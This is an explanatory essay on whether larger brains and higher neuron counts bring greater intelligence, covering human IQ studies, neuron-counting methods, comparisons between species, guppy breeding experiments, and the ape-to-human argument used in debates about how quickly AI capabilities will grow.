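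A gain of 20 to 30 IQ points would move an average person past 91 to 98 percent of the population. Because IQ only ranks people, it can't be used to tell whether that gain more or less than doubles a person's output. Years of schooling have a true zero, so they can be compared in percentage terms. Nave's team found that an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume was associated with an extra 0.4 years of education. For someone with 15 years of schooling and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres, that is 2.7 percent more schooling for 6.7 percent more volume, an elasticity of 0.4. However, schooling is a poor measure of mental ability, since the length of a degree course doesn't depend on how able the student is.

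### How far the line can stretch

About 95 percent of people have a brain within 20 percent of the average size. The largest brain in that group is 1.5 times the size of the smallest, which is about six tenths of a doubling. No healthy human brain is close to twice the average size, so the estimate for a full doubling is extrapolated from smaller differences.

Nave and colleagues observed that the relation between brain volume and test scores seemed weaker, or even absent, among people with the smallest and largest brains in their sample. They had few such people, so the flattening could be due to chance. If it is real, extrapolating from mid-sized brains would overstate the benefit of a much larger one.

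Brain volume is also correlated with other traits. Good health in early life, for example, might produce both a larger brain and better connections within it, and the connections may contribute more to a high score than the size does. The sibling and genetic studies make it unlikely that such traits explain the whole correlation, but they don't show how much of the slope is due to size alone. Doubling a brain's volume without improving anything else might therefore add less than 20 points.

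The human brain's design has also never undergone natural selection at twice its current size. Signals would have further to travel, and the blood supply and the timing of growth would have to change. AI developers face a milder version of this problem when they enlarge a network, and they respond by giving it more data and adjusting its training. A species could evolve similar adjustments as its brains grew over many generations, but a single person with a doubled brain would lack them and would have no more years of experience to learn from than anyone else.

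### Sex differences and abnormal brains

Men have larger brains than women on average. In Nave's sample, the correlation between sex and brain volume was 0.62. With roughly equal numbers of men and women, the average man's brain was therefore about 1.2 standard deviations larger than the average woman's. At 3 to 4.5 IQ points per standard deviation, men should score about 4 to 6 points higher. But Nave's team found only small sex differences on all their tests, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes the difference in average intelligence as very small or absent.

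Brain volume predicts scores about equally well within each sex. The correlation was 0.15 among men and 0.16 among women in Nave's study, and 0.26 for both sexes in Pietschnig's meta-analysis. But the slope found within each sex doesn't hold between men and women. Other features of the brain probably compensate for the difference in size. Nave's team mention that women have a thicker cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

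The sex difference in brain size shows that, even within one species, a difference in design can cancel the expected effect of a size difference as large as any that researchers can study in healthy groups. Size may still have an effect, because a smaller brain can match a larger one if it is organized differently, much as a newer chess engine on a slower computer can match an older engine on a faster one.

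Abnormally large brains, a condition called megalencephaly, are even harder to interpret. The condition often comes with epilepsy or delayed development, though some people who have it are of ordinary intelligence. These cases show that extra volume alone is not enough to raise intelligence. We can infer little from them about the benefits of a healthy brain of the same size, because whatever made the brain grow too much may also have damaged it. Pietschnig's team found that volume still correlated with IQ at 0.21 in samples of patients, whose conditions included autism, schizophrenia and brain injuries, so illness may weaken the relation without removing it.

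### Counting neurons instead of volume

Volume is a crude measure of a brain's hardware because it includes blood vessels, supporting cells and, in some studies, fluid. Nave's team measured grey matter, white matter and fluid separately and found that grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies, was most strongly related to test scores. Its coefficient was 0.13, compared with 0.06 for white matter, which is mostly connecting fibres, and 0.05 for fluid. This fits the idea that neurons matter more than total volume, but grey matter also contains much besides neurons.

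The obvious next step would be to count the neurons of people who had taken an IQ test. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that nobody has done this as far as its author knows. One way of counting neurons is to dissolve the brain, so researchers using it would need brains from people who had taken a good test while alive. The post also offers a guess at why more neurons might help with unfamiliar puzzles. A brain with too few must use each neuron for many different concepts, which could make the concepts interfere with one another.

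Researchers disagree about what the correlation between brain volume and intelligence implies about the number of neurons. Pietschnig and colleagues argue that the correlation is too weak for neuron number to be a likely explanation of why people differ in intelligence. That inference would be sound if volume closely tracked neuron number, but if it doesn't, intelligence could correlate much more strongly with neuron number than with volume.

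If volume predicts IQ only because people with larger brains have more neurons, the correlation between volume and IQ equals the correlation between volume and neuron number multiplied by the correlation between neuron number and IQ. If volume and neuron number had a correlation of 0.5, a correlation of 0.25 between volume and IQ would imply one of 0.5 between neuron number and IQ, or 7.5 IQ points for each standard deviation of neuron number. The gain from doubling neuron number would then depend on how much it varies between people. If its standard deviation were 10 percent, a doubling would add about 50 IQ points on the same straight line. If it were 20 percent, a doubling would be fewer than four standard deviations and would add about 29 points.

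## Neuron counts and ability across species

Human brains vary too little in size to show what a doubling would do. Brain mass varies by a factor of about 100,000 among mammals, so comparisons between species cover many doublings. But species also differ in their bodies, senses, diets and brain structure, and no single test suits them all. For example, a crow given the same puzzle box as a gorilla has to solve it without hands.

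### How to count neurons

Textbooks long stated that the human brain had 100 billion neurons. When Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent questioned senior neuroscientists in 2007, most believed that the number was known, but none could name an original source. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports this and reviews results from the isotropic fractionator, a counting method that she and Lent introduced in 2005.

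Older methods count cells in thin slices under a microscope and extrapolate to the whole brain. This is slow, and some regions contain far more neurons per gram than others. The isotropic fractionator removes the unevenness by destroying the tissue. A researcher grinds part of a brain in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei intact, and shakes the liquid until the nuclei are spread evenly through it. A dye that binds to DNA makes the nuclei visible. The researcher counts them in a few tiny samples, then uses an antibody to find what fraction contain NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of neurons. The number of neurons is

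nuclei per millilitre × volume in millilitres × fraction with NeuN

With 2 million nuclei per millilitre, 50 millilitres of liquid and NeuN in 40 percent of the nuclei, the tissue contained 40 million neurons.

According to *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, the method assumes that every cell ends up in the liquid and has exactly one nucleus. A few kinds of neuron lack NeuN, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes them as too rare to affect counts for large regions. For *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, researchers counted 60 to 300 nuclei in each of four samples, which implies a sampling error of roughly 3 to 7 percent. *All brains are made of this* cites two comparisons in which the method gave results similar to counts from brain slices. Errors of this size matter little when species differ by factors of ten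 or a hundred.

### Brain mass and neuron number

Herculano-Houzel fitted a power law to each of three groups of mammals, in which brain mass M grows as N^s, where N is the number of neurons. N therefore grows as M^(1/s), so doubling the mass multiplies the number of neurons by 2^(1/s).

| Group | s for the whole brain | Extra neurons when brain mass doubles | s for the cerebral cortex | Extra cortical neurons when cortex mass doubles |
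|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodents | 1.550 | 56% | 1.744 | 49% |
| Insectivores, such as moles | 1.016 | 98% | 1.520 | 58% |
| Primates | 1.056 | 93% | 1.077 | 90% |

A primate brain twice as heavy as another has nearly twice as many neurons, while a rodent brain twice as heavy has about 50% more. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, which take up much of the extra space. The difference compounds with each doubling, so a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain (86 billion) would weigh 35 kg, about four times as much as a blue whale's brain. Azevedo (2009) calculated that a rodent with 100 billion neurons would weigh 109 tons, while a primate with that many would weigh 73 kg.

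*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the rodent rule also holds for even-toed hoofed mammals, such as cattle, and for afrotherians, the group that includes elephants. Neuron counts may explain why monkeys behave more flexibly than cows and horses, even though cow and horse brains are four to five times as heavy as a macaque's.

Birds pack their neurons even more densely than primates do. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) examined 28 species and found that parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. They had about four times as many as rodents, according to Lewis's *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) reports that a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque,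 though the macaw's brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon. One likely reason for this density is that a heavy brain makes flying harder.

The table combines Herculano-Houzel's figures with those in AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019). The last column is the number of neurons divided by the mass.

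| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara, a large rodent | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 21 million |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 71 million |
| Squirrel monkey | 30 g | 3.2 billion | 106 million |
| Owl monkey | 16 g | 1.5 billion | 96 million |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 150 million |
| Grey parrot | 9 g | 1.6 billion | 182 million |
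| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 57 million |

The capybara and the grey parrot have about the same number of neurons, although the capybara's brain is more than eight times as heavy. Brain mass is therefore a poor measure of hardware when comparing distantly related species.

Species also differ in where their neurons are located. Scientists usually associate intelligent behaviour with the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals is mainly the cerebral cortex. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps to control movement and may also contribute to thinking. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* gives the ratio of pallial to cerebellar neurons as 0.26 in mammals, 0.98 in songbirds and 1.6 in parrots. A parrot would therefore have considerably more pallial neurons than a monkey with the same total number of neurons.

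### Four shifts in 300 million years

*The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compiles neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals, including new counts for 107 reptiles. An average bird has about 21 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same body mass, and an average mammal has about 20 times as many. Larger brains account for a factor of about six in birds and eight in mammals, and denser packing of neurons accounts for the rest. A 90 kg Nile crocodile has about 83 million neurons, half as many as a goldcrest, a 4.5 g bird.

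Kverková's team then used a family tree of the species to find where the relation between brain mass and neuron number had changed. They found only four major shifts towards more neurons: at the origin of birds, at the origin of mammals, within birds (in the branch that includes parrots, songbirds, owls and hawks), and in monkeys and apes. They found no major shift within reptiles, but cautioned that studying more species might reveal other shifts.

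Energy use may explain why the shifts were so rare. Brains with more neurons use more energy even at rest, and reptiles survive partly by using very little. Kverková and colleagues suggest that once birds and mammals were using a lot of energy to keep warm, extra neurons raised their total energy use by a smaller proportion and could make up for the increase by helping the animal find food.

The small number of shifts also limits what statistics can prove. If all parrots inherited both dense brains and clever behaviour from one ancestor, adding 50 more parrot species to the comparison does not add 50 independent pieces of evidence that the neurons caused the behaviour. Researchers can correct for family relationships, but the comparison still rests on only four shifts.

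### Should brain size be adjusted for body size?

Before neuron counts were available, biologists had to explain why humans outperform animals with larger brains. Many chose the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the one expected for its body weight:

EQ = actual brain mass / expected brain mass

In Harry Jerison's version for mammals, the expected brain mass in grams is 0.12 × W^(2/3), where W is body weight in grams. For a 70 kg mammal, that is about 204 grams. A human of that weight with a 1,500 gram brain has an EQ of 7.4, higher than that of any other mammal. The idea behind the measure is that a larger body needs more brain to run it, so only the surplus is available for thinking.

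The human EQ depends heavily on which species are used to predict brain size. It falls to just over 3 when humans are compared with monkeys and apes instead of all mammals. When Herculano-Houzel left the great apes out of a primate comparison, the human brain was within 10 percent of the expected size. By that standard, human brains are ordinary in size, and gorillas stand out because their bodies are unusually large.

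Because EQ is a ratio, it also doesn't measure how many grams of brain an animal has beyond what its body size predicts. At an EQ of 2, a 10 gram brain is 5 grams heavier than predicted, and a 1,000 gram brain is 500 grams heavier. Capuchin monkeys have much higher EQs than gorillas, but gorillas do better in laboratory tests.

That ranking comes from Robert Deaner and colleagues, who combined many experiments on primates. Some species did consistently better across a broad range of tasks, and the researchers treated this as a general ability to handle new situations. In 2007 they compared how well eight measures of brain size predicted that ability, according to Grand Valley State University. Total brain size and total neocortex size (the neocortex makes up most of the cerebral cortex) predicted it best, ahead of the measures adjusted for body size.

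In *Bigger is smarter* (2007), Deaner said that the team had too few species to settle whether body size matters, and that some correction for it was probably necessary. Without one, he could not explain why men and women have similar average IQs despite the difference in brain size, or why elephants are not smarter than people.

*Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes Deaner's scores as neither accurate nor comprehensive, and finds that body size predicted them better than brain size did. Larger primates may have been better able to use the test equipment. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* also cites a finding that mouse lemurs did as well as monkeys on a set of tests for primates, although their brains are 1/200 the size. That report is second-hand, but if it is right, either those tests were too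 easy to separate the species or brain size matters less among primates than Deaner's results suggest.

*A farewell to EQ* proposes a smaller correction for body size. It compares males and females of the same primate species, which differ in body size but presumably have similar abilities. Within a species, brain size grows roughly as body weight to the power 0.27. A body ten times as heavy would then need a brain about 1.9 times as large, compared with 4.6 times under Jerison's formula. The new measure fits primate test results better than EQ does. It also keeps most of the advantage of a large brain, so it is close to Deaner's position.

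### Self-control, puzzle boxes and new foods

Tests that include more distant relatives have produced less consistent results. *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean and colleagues, 2014) tested 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for the food. In the other, a researcher repeatedly hid food in one place and then moved it to another while the animal watched. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but species that lived in larger groups did not.

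Ravens and other members of the crow family soon complicated this result by doing about as well as great apes on the tube task with far smaller brains. *Bird brains* describes neuron number as a possible explanation, since these birds have so many forebrain neurons. Across birds and primates, success on the task does tend to rise with the number of pallial neurons, but the analysis that found this did not rule out other reasons for related species to score alike.

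The tube task is also a narrow test. An animal may do badly because it sees poorly, or well because it has met glass before, whatever its self-control. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a broader comparison in which ravens again did well. But when researchers compared apes, crows and pigeons in five areas of ability, neuron number poorly predicted the level they finally reached. It may have predicted how quickly they learned and how flexibly they adjusted a rule to a new situation. If so, a test that allows unlimited practice will underestimate the value of extra neurons.

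In 2016 Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave zoo animals from 39 carnivore species a latched metal box with food inside, with the box scaled to the animal's size. Species with large brains for their body mass opened the box more often, which favours relative brain size over absolute size. Manual dexterity did not predict success, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

Bears were the most successful family, opening the box in about 70 percent of cases. Neuron counts don't easily explain this. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons* examined eight carnivore species and found that a brown bear's cortex has only about as many neurons as a cat's, though it is ten times as large. Either the number of cortical neurons matters little for opening boxes, or persistence and strength helped the bears. Too few of the tested species had known neuron counts to decide between these explanations.

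Observing animals in the wild avoids some of the problems with test equipment. Ornithologists publish short notes when they see a bird eat an unfamiliar food or use a new feeding technique, and a database covering 1960 to 2020 contains more than 4,400 such reports. Neuron counts exist for 111 bird species, or 99 without owls, which are hard to observe because they are nocturnal. Among those 99, species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more often. The relation held after adjusting for body mass, how much researchers had studied each species and how closely the species were related. The number of neurons in the brainstem, which is less involved in thinking, was a weaker predictor.

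These birds also suggest why the dispute between absolute and relative brain size has lasted so long. The pallium makes up much of a bird's brain, so adding many neurons to it increases both absolute and relative brain size. Both measures then predict innovation, even if innovation depends on neuron number. Neither measure is reliable alone. The greater adjutant, a large stork, had the heaviest brain (about 34 grams) of 1,976 bird species in one collection, but ranked only 300th after adjustment for body size. Kverková and colleagues found that birds with large brains for their bodies also tend to have denser neurons, a pattern that does not hold for mammals in general. Relative brain size may therefore be a better guide to neuron number in birds than in mammals.

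Counts of innovations depend on what observers consider worth publishing. A crow that drops nuts in front of cars attracts more attention than a pigeon that tries a new seed. Adjusting for the number of papers about a species reduces this bias, but ornithologists who already think crows are clever may watch them differently.

Researchers also haven't settled which brain region to measure. In tests of executive function (planning, attention and self-control) covering 46 primate species, the best single predictor was the size of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and the best model also included total brain size. *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance* (Ströckens, 2022) narrows the count in crows to associative areas, which combine information instead of handling one sense or movement. With many regions to choose from, a researcher will usually find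 one that fits a small set of species, so a measure chosen in advance deserves more trust.

Like IQ scores, these results do not provide an exponent relating ability to neuron count. Herculano-Houzel conjectured that ability might grow exponentially with neuron count, because neurons work in combination, and that it might jump once a brain passed some critical size. If growth were exponential, tripling the neurons would add more ability in an ape than in a small monkey. She did not measure how ability grows, and the tests above cannot distinguish exponential growth from steady or diminishing gains.

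### Rating parrots and monkeys without knowing which is which

AI Impacts tried to separate the effects of neuron count and brain design. A mammal's neocortex has six layers with neurons arranged in columns, whereas a bird's pallium has clusters of neurons without those layers. If birds and primates with equal numbers of neurons had equal abilities, that would suggest that more than one design can work well given enough hardware.

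Tegan McCaslin compared two primates with two parrots. The owl monkey and the grey parrot have about 1.5 billion neurons each, and the squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw have about 3 billion each. Few tests have been given to both birds and primates, so she collected published descriptions of wild behaviour. She included close relatives of each species and, where she could, removed details that would identify an animal as a bird or a primate. Online workers then rated how cognitively complex the behaviour was in four categories, and how much evidence each category provided about intelligence.

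Informal observations of behaviour can give some indication of intelligence. Among humans, according to studies cited by AI Impacts, test scores correlated at 0.6 with spouses' ratings of each other's intelligence and at 0.38 with strangers' ratings after a short video. Among primates, the number of reports of behaviour such as tool use correlated at 0.7 with laboratory results. However, nobody had validated the method for comparing birds with primates.

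The table shows differences in average rating. In the first two columns, a positive number means that raters favoured the animal with more neurons; in the last two, it means that they favoured the primate.

| Category | Squirrel monkey minus owl monkey | Macaw minus grey parrot | Squirrel monkey minus macaw | Owl monkey minus grey parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.1 | No tool use found in either |
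| Navigation and shelter | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Social behaviour | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Care of young | – | −0.4 | 0.1 | – |

Raters considered tool use the best evidence of intelligence and gave the two animals with more neurons much higher ratings for it. They did not systematically favour birds or primates, rating primates higher on navigation and birds somewhat higher on social behaviour. AI Impacts concluded that the survey was weak evidence that birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons have similar abilities.

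The advantage of having more neurons came entirely from tool use. In the other three categories, the differences between large and small brains were slight, went in both directions and could all be due to chance. McCaslin had found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, so the survey treated them as not doing so, and the tool-use ratings compared a described behaviour with its absence. Yet grey parrots can use tools in captivity, and both animals may be warier of unfamiliar objects. Much of the material on grey parrots also came from two sources by the same author. If biologists had watched both animals for longer, the largest result in the survey might have shrunk or disappeared.

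Other weaknesses make the comparison between birds and primates hard to interpret. Primatologists describe calls in much more detail than ornithologists do, and navigating in the air differs from navigating in trees. The species were also matched on total neurons but not on pallial neurons. Herculano-Houzel's counts give the owl monkey about 0.44 billion neurons in its cortex and the squirrel monkey about 1.3 billion. If nearly all of a parrot's neurons are in its pallium and cerebellum, the average ratio for parrots implies about 1 billion pallial neurons in the grey parrot and 1.9 billion in the macaw. Equal ratings would then mean either that the birds had less ability per pallial neuron or that the survey was too noisy to detect their advantage.

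The page is also inconsistent about the number of participants. Its summary gives 83, the description of the final survey gives 104, and the analysis uses 77 after excluding people who had not understood the task. A separate panel of six, which included McCaslin and other researchers, agreed that the owl monkey came last. McCaslin had written the descriptions, so she, at least, knew which animal each one described.

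A survey of only four animals, two of each size, could not have established a general rule even if it had been perfect. AI Impacts had found that a twofold difference in neuron count was about the smallest that reliably showed up in primates' laboratory scores, so the effect the survey was meant to detect was near the limit of what better data could show.

### Elephants, whales and bees

Elephants are the most obvious problem for any theory that ties ability to brain size. In 2009 Herculano-Houzel speculated that elephant brains might follow something like the rodent rule and have far fewer neurons than human brains. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The elephant brain in numbers* by counting the neurons.

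| | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant, predicted from the rodent rule | 23 billion | 3 billion |
| African elephant, predicted from the primate rule | 241 billion | 62 billion |
| African elephant, measured | 257 billion | Under 6 billion |
| Human, measured | 86 billion | 16 billion |

The speculation was wrong about the whole brain, since the elephant has three times as many neurons as a human. But 251 billion of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, possibly because of specialized senses and movements, such as control of the trunk. The number of neurons in its cortex was much closer to the rodent prediction than to the primate one.

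Elephants have more neurons than people, so total neuron number fails as a general measure of intelligence. Counting only cortical neurons still gives the expected order, with humans above elephants. This measure deserves some suspicion, because researchers first replaced brain mass with total neurons and then total neurons with cortical neurons, and each change kept humans on top. The bird data provide independent support for focusing on the pallium, since pallial neurons predicted innovation better than brainstem neurons did.

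Even the number of cortical neurons may not track intelligence in whales. An early estimate based on brain volume and neuron density put the false killer whale at about 11 billion cortical neurons and humans at 11.5 billion. But in 2014 Mortensen and colleagues counted neurons in slices from long-finned pilot whales and estimated about 37 billion in the neocortex, compared with 21 to 26 billion in humans by similar methods. Nobody has given pilot whales a broad set of tests, so one can either conclude that neuron number is misleading or admit that we don't know how intelligent they are. *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals* argues that how neurons are connected may matter at least as much as how many there are, and that research on these connections in marine mammals has barely begun.

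A honeybee has only about a million neurons, yet it can learn to choose whichever of two pictures matches one it has just seen, and then apply the rule to new pictures. An ability that sounds advanced may need very little hardware if evolution has produced an efficient circuit for it, so a single impressive behaviour is weak evidence of a powerful brain. Extra neurons may still be useful, since no bee has anything like a crow's range of abilities.

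Critics have recently argued more generally against relying on neuron counts alone. The debate arose partly from Herculano-Houzel's claim that extinct animals should have had similar abilities to living animals with similar numbers of forebrain neurons. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) replies that the relation between neuron counts and ability is too noisy to support such inferences, especially between distant relatives with very different bodies and brains. It cites several authors who doubt that neuron number is decisive, including Barron and Mourmourakis. Its opponents consider the number of forebrain neurons the best available brain-based measure of ability in birds and mammals, but the paper says that they too found the link insufficient for predicting behaviour. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, 2024) also questions brain size as a measure of processing capacity,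 and looks to the organization of the forebrain to explain birds' abilities.

These objections are strongest against a single ranking of all animals. A noisy relation can still be real, as the one between human brain volume and IQ is. The evidence that more neurons go with greater ability is better within groups that have more similar brain designs, such as birds or primates, than between elephants and humans.

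### Breeding guppies for larger brains

All these comparisons leave the direction of cause uncertain. A species may need both a large brain and clever behaviour because it eats varied food, or it may live longer and have more time to learn. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues investigated this by breeding guppies, small tropical fish, for brain size. In each generation they chose parents with unusually large or small brains for their bodies. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed in size by about 9 percent.

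Female fish from the large-brained lines were better at using the number of shapes on a card to find food. This experiment is the closest animal research has come to changing the hardware and measuring the result. Since the fish came from one original population and lived in similar conditions, differences in diet or habitat cannot explain the gap.

*Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* reports that neuron number also changed along with brain size in these lines. But individuals with larger brains do not always have more neurons. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* describes 19 male mice of the same age in which those with more brain cells tended to have smaller ones, so brain size did not indicate neuron number. Herculano-Houzel's preliminary data on rats suggested the same. If this is also true of humans, the correlation between brain volume and IQ may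 have little to do with neuron number.

Breeding guppies for larger brains is still not equivalent to doubling a computer's hardware. Some of the genes that enlarge the brain could also affect appetite, boldness or the connections between neurons, and a hungrier or calmer fish may learn faster in a test with a food reward. The difference in brain size was also small, and one learning task cannot show whether the fish became more capable in general. In a later experiment with a predator, large-brained females survived better than small-brained females, but large-brained males did not survive better than small-brained males.

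Kotrschal's team also found that the large-brained lines developed smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer offspring. A larger brain can therefore improve learning and still be a net disadvantage to the animal, so the rarity of large brains in nature is poor evidence that extra neurons add little ability.

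## From ape to human, and from brains to machines

People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees, among our closest living relatives, have not. In debates about how fast AI will improve, this comparison comes up more often than any other evidence from animals. The usual argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.
2. The two brains have similar designs.
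3. Humans have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees.
4. The extra size explains most of the extra achievement.
5. A modest increase in a machine's hardware could therefore make it vastly more capable.

Most of the disagreement is about whether brain size explains human achievement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 paper for MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it mostly doesn't, although he thought AI could overtake people very quickly. He put the size difference at fourfold but wrote that this "tells us very little", because most of the differences between the species were "almost certainly algorithmic". Natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so he reasoned that humans would probably have evolved much sooner if enlarging an early ancestor's brain had been enough to produce them.

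The claim that the designs are similar has better support. Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. By her primate rule, tripling a brain's mass multiplies its neurons by about 2.8, so our ancestors gained neurons nearly in proportion to the extra tissue. Yudkowsky also noted that the overall anatomy has hardly changed since the two lineages separated. He attributed this to how slowly evolution builds complex machinery. A mutation that is useful only alongside an earlier one can't spread until the earlier one is common, and there have been only a few hundred thousand generations. But neuron counts and gross anatomy don't show how the neurons are connected, so the brain's algorithms could still have improved greatly.

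### Three million years of brain growth

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee lineage. *The Meaning of Brain Size* (Schoenemann, 2010) reports that researchers have estimated brain volume for more than 150 hominin fossils. These estimates show roughly a threefold increase over more than three million years, or about 4 percent every 100,000 years. The compute used in the largest AI training runs has grown fourfold a year in recent years, a rate at which it triples in about ten months.

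Larger brains use more energy, take longer to mature and make birth more dangerous. Schoenemann concludes that larger brains must have brought some substantial benefit, presumably in behaviour, though it is unclear exactly which abilities natural selection favoured.

Yudkowsky tried to learn more from the same record by considering how the body divides energy among its organs. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Natural selection should shift energy between organs until an extra unit contributes about equally to reproduction wherever the body uses it. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with only 19 percent. If further thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and free that energy for other organs. Hominin brains grew instead, so he inferred that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar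 effect the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may use so much more light that they spend more on lighting in total.

This inference assumes that energy remained equally hard to obtain. The Scientist's *Study: Faster Metabolism Boosted Human Brains* reports that humans burn 400 more calories a day than chimpanzees, pound for pound. If better food or better ways of getting it gave hominins more energy, they could have sustained larger brains even without better algorithms. The record also reflects reproductive success, which is only loosely related to thinking. John von Neumann, for example, was one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century and had one child. Yudkowsky accepted that the fossils give almost no quantitative information about how much enlarging a brain helps if its algorithms stay the same.

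He did think they refuted one pessimistic view, that steady gains in intelligence always require exponential increases in hardware, because our ancestors needed only a fourfold increase rather than a hundredfold one. But a fourfold increase is two doublings, which could produce a large gain even on a logarithmic scale if each doubling adds enough. The estimate of 20 to 30 IQ points per doubling among humans also describes steady gains from exponential growth in hardware, and the fossil record is consistent with it.

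Larger brains also seem to have stopped mattering so much to reproduction. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people have now, and many mothers survive giving birth to babies with larger-than-average heads. Yudkowsky inferred that there had been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolutionary history. Either a larger brain no longer improved thinking by much, or better thinking no longer led to many more children, and we cannot tell which from skulls.

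### Twelve standard deviations

Carl Shulman has made a more direct calculation, measuring differences in brain size in standard deviations among living people. If each standard deviation multiplies brain size by 1.1, a threefold increase is ln 3 / ln 1.1, or about 12, standard deviations. A mouse has about 75 million neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by the same calculation they are 74 standard deviations apart.

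Shulman combined these gaps with a correlation of 0.3 between neuron number and IQ, so each standard deviation of brain size corresponds to 4.5 IQ points. The table gives the resulting IQ gaps, along with the gaps if each standard deviation is a fixed 10 percent of the average human brain.

| Compared with a human | Size ratio | Gap, if equal ratios count equally | Expected IQ gap | Gap, if equal amounts count equally | Expected IQ gap |
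|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 3 | 11.5 standard deviations | 52 points | 6.7 standard deviations | 30 points |
| Mouse | 1,130 | 74 standard deviations | 330 points | 10 standard deviations | 45 points |

Counting in equal amounts instead of ratios gives a mouse an IQ of 55, which is absurd, so Shulman's ratios work better for large gaps. The results still aren't IQs in the ordinary sense, since no test could measure an IQ of −230. The calculation is mainly useful for showing how narrow the human range is compared with the differences between species.

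It also assumes that the trend among people continues far outside the human range and holds between species, though it already fails between men and women. The correlation of 0.3 is also for brain volume, not neuron number.

As a rough check, a gap of 52 points would give an average chimpanzee an IQ of about 48. Most people with an IQ near 50 can hold a simple conversation, and no chimpanzee can. Applying the relationship between brain size and IQ among humans to chimpanzees therefore predicts too small a gap, at least in language. Either extra brain tissue raised intelligence more between apes and humans than it does among humans, or something besides size caused much of the difference.

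### What evolution was selecting for

In a 2018 essay on how fast AI might improve, Paul Christiano argued that chimpanzee evolution was "not primarily selecting for making and using technology" or for doing science. Richard Ngo quotes the argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on these abilities, so there may be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at them but that natural selection didn't favor. Even passing on knowledge mostly helps the group, while natural selection acts largely on individuals.

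Christiano argued that such abilities improved very quickly largely because natural selection had begun to favor them. He expected no similar jump from AI projects, because their developers always try to make systems more useful, and progress tends to be steadier when somebody is deliberately working on it. If he is right, the comparison with chimpanzees also overstates the returns to hardware. After millions of years of selection for scientific ability, a chimpanzee-sized brain might be much better at science than any chimpanzee's.

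Ngo found the argument plausible but far from conclusive. He thought there was only a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Evolution may have had no easy improvement available, because culture may be of little use to an animal until its memory and social skills are already good, or too complicated to evolve without them.

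He also doubted that AI developers would notice every simple, powerful improvement, and gave that 30 percent. For example, researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early version in *Perceptrons*. Developers may also be unable to train directly for what they want. They trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped wider abilities would follow, much as evolution selected for survival and eventually produced scientists. If a neglected method needs a lot of compute to work well, discovering it late could cause a larger jump than discovering it early. This is consistent with Gundlach's finding that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run.

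### Culture

Another problem with the argument is that the achievements attributed to the brain also depend on inherited knowledge. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes intelligent modern people stranded in the wild who failed to work out how to prepare foods that local people ate routinely. Human brains have apparently not grown in the past 20,000 years, so nearly all the progress from stone tools to spacecraft happened on the same hardware, as knowledge accumulated. Testing the effect of hardware would require a comparison in which hardware changed while knowledge stayed fixed.

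Researchers disagree about what allowed people to accumulate that knowledge. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe "individual cognition" accounts, in which humans have more complex cultures mainly because evolution made individuals more intelligent. Henrich and others put more weight on skills for learning from one another, such as imitation, teaching and language. One piece of evidence for their view is that chimpanzees do nearly as well as small children in tests of memory and simple physical reasoning but much worse in tests of imitation.

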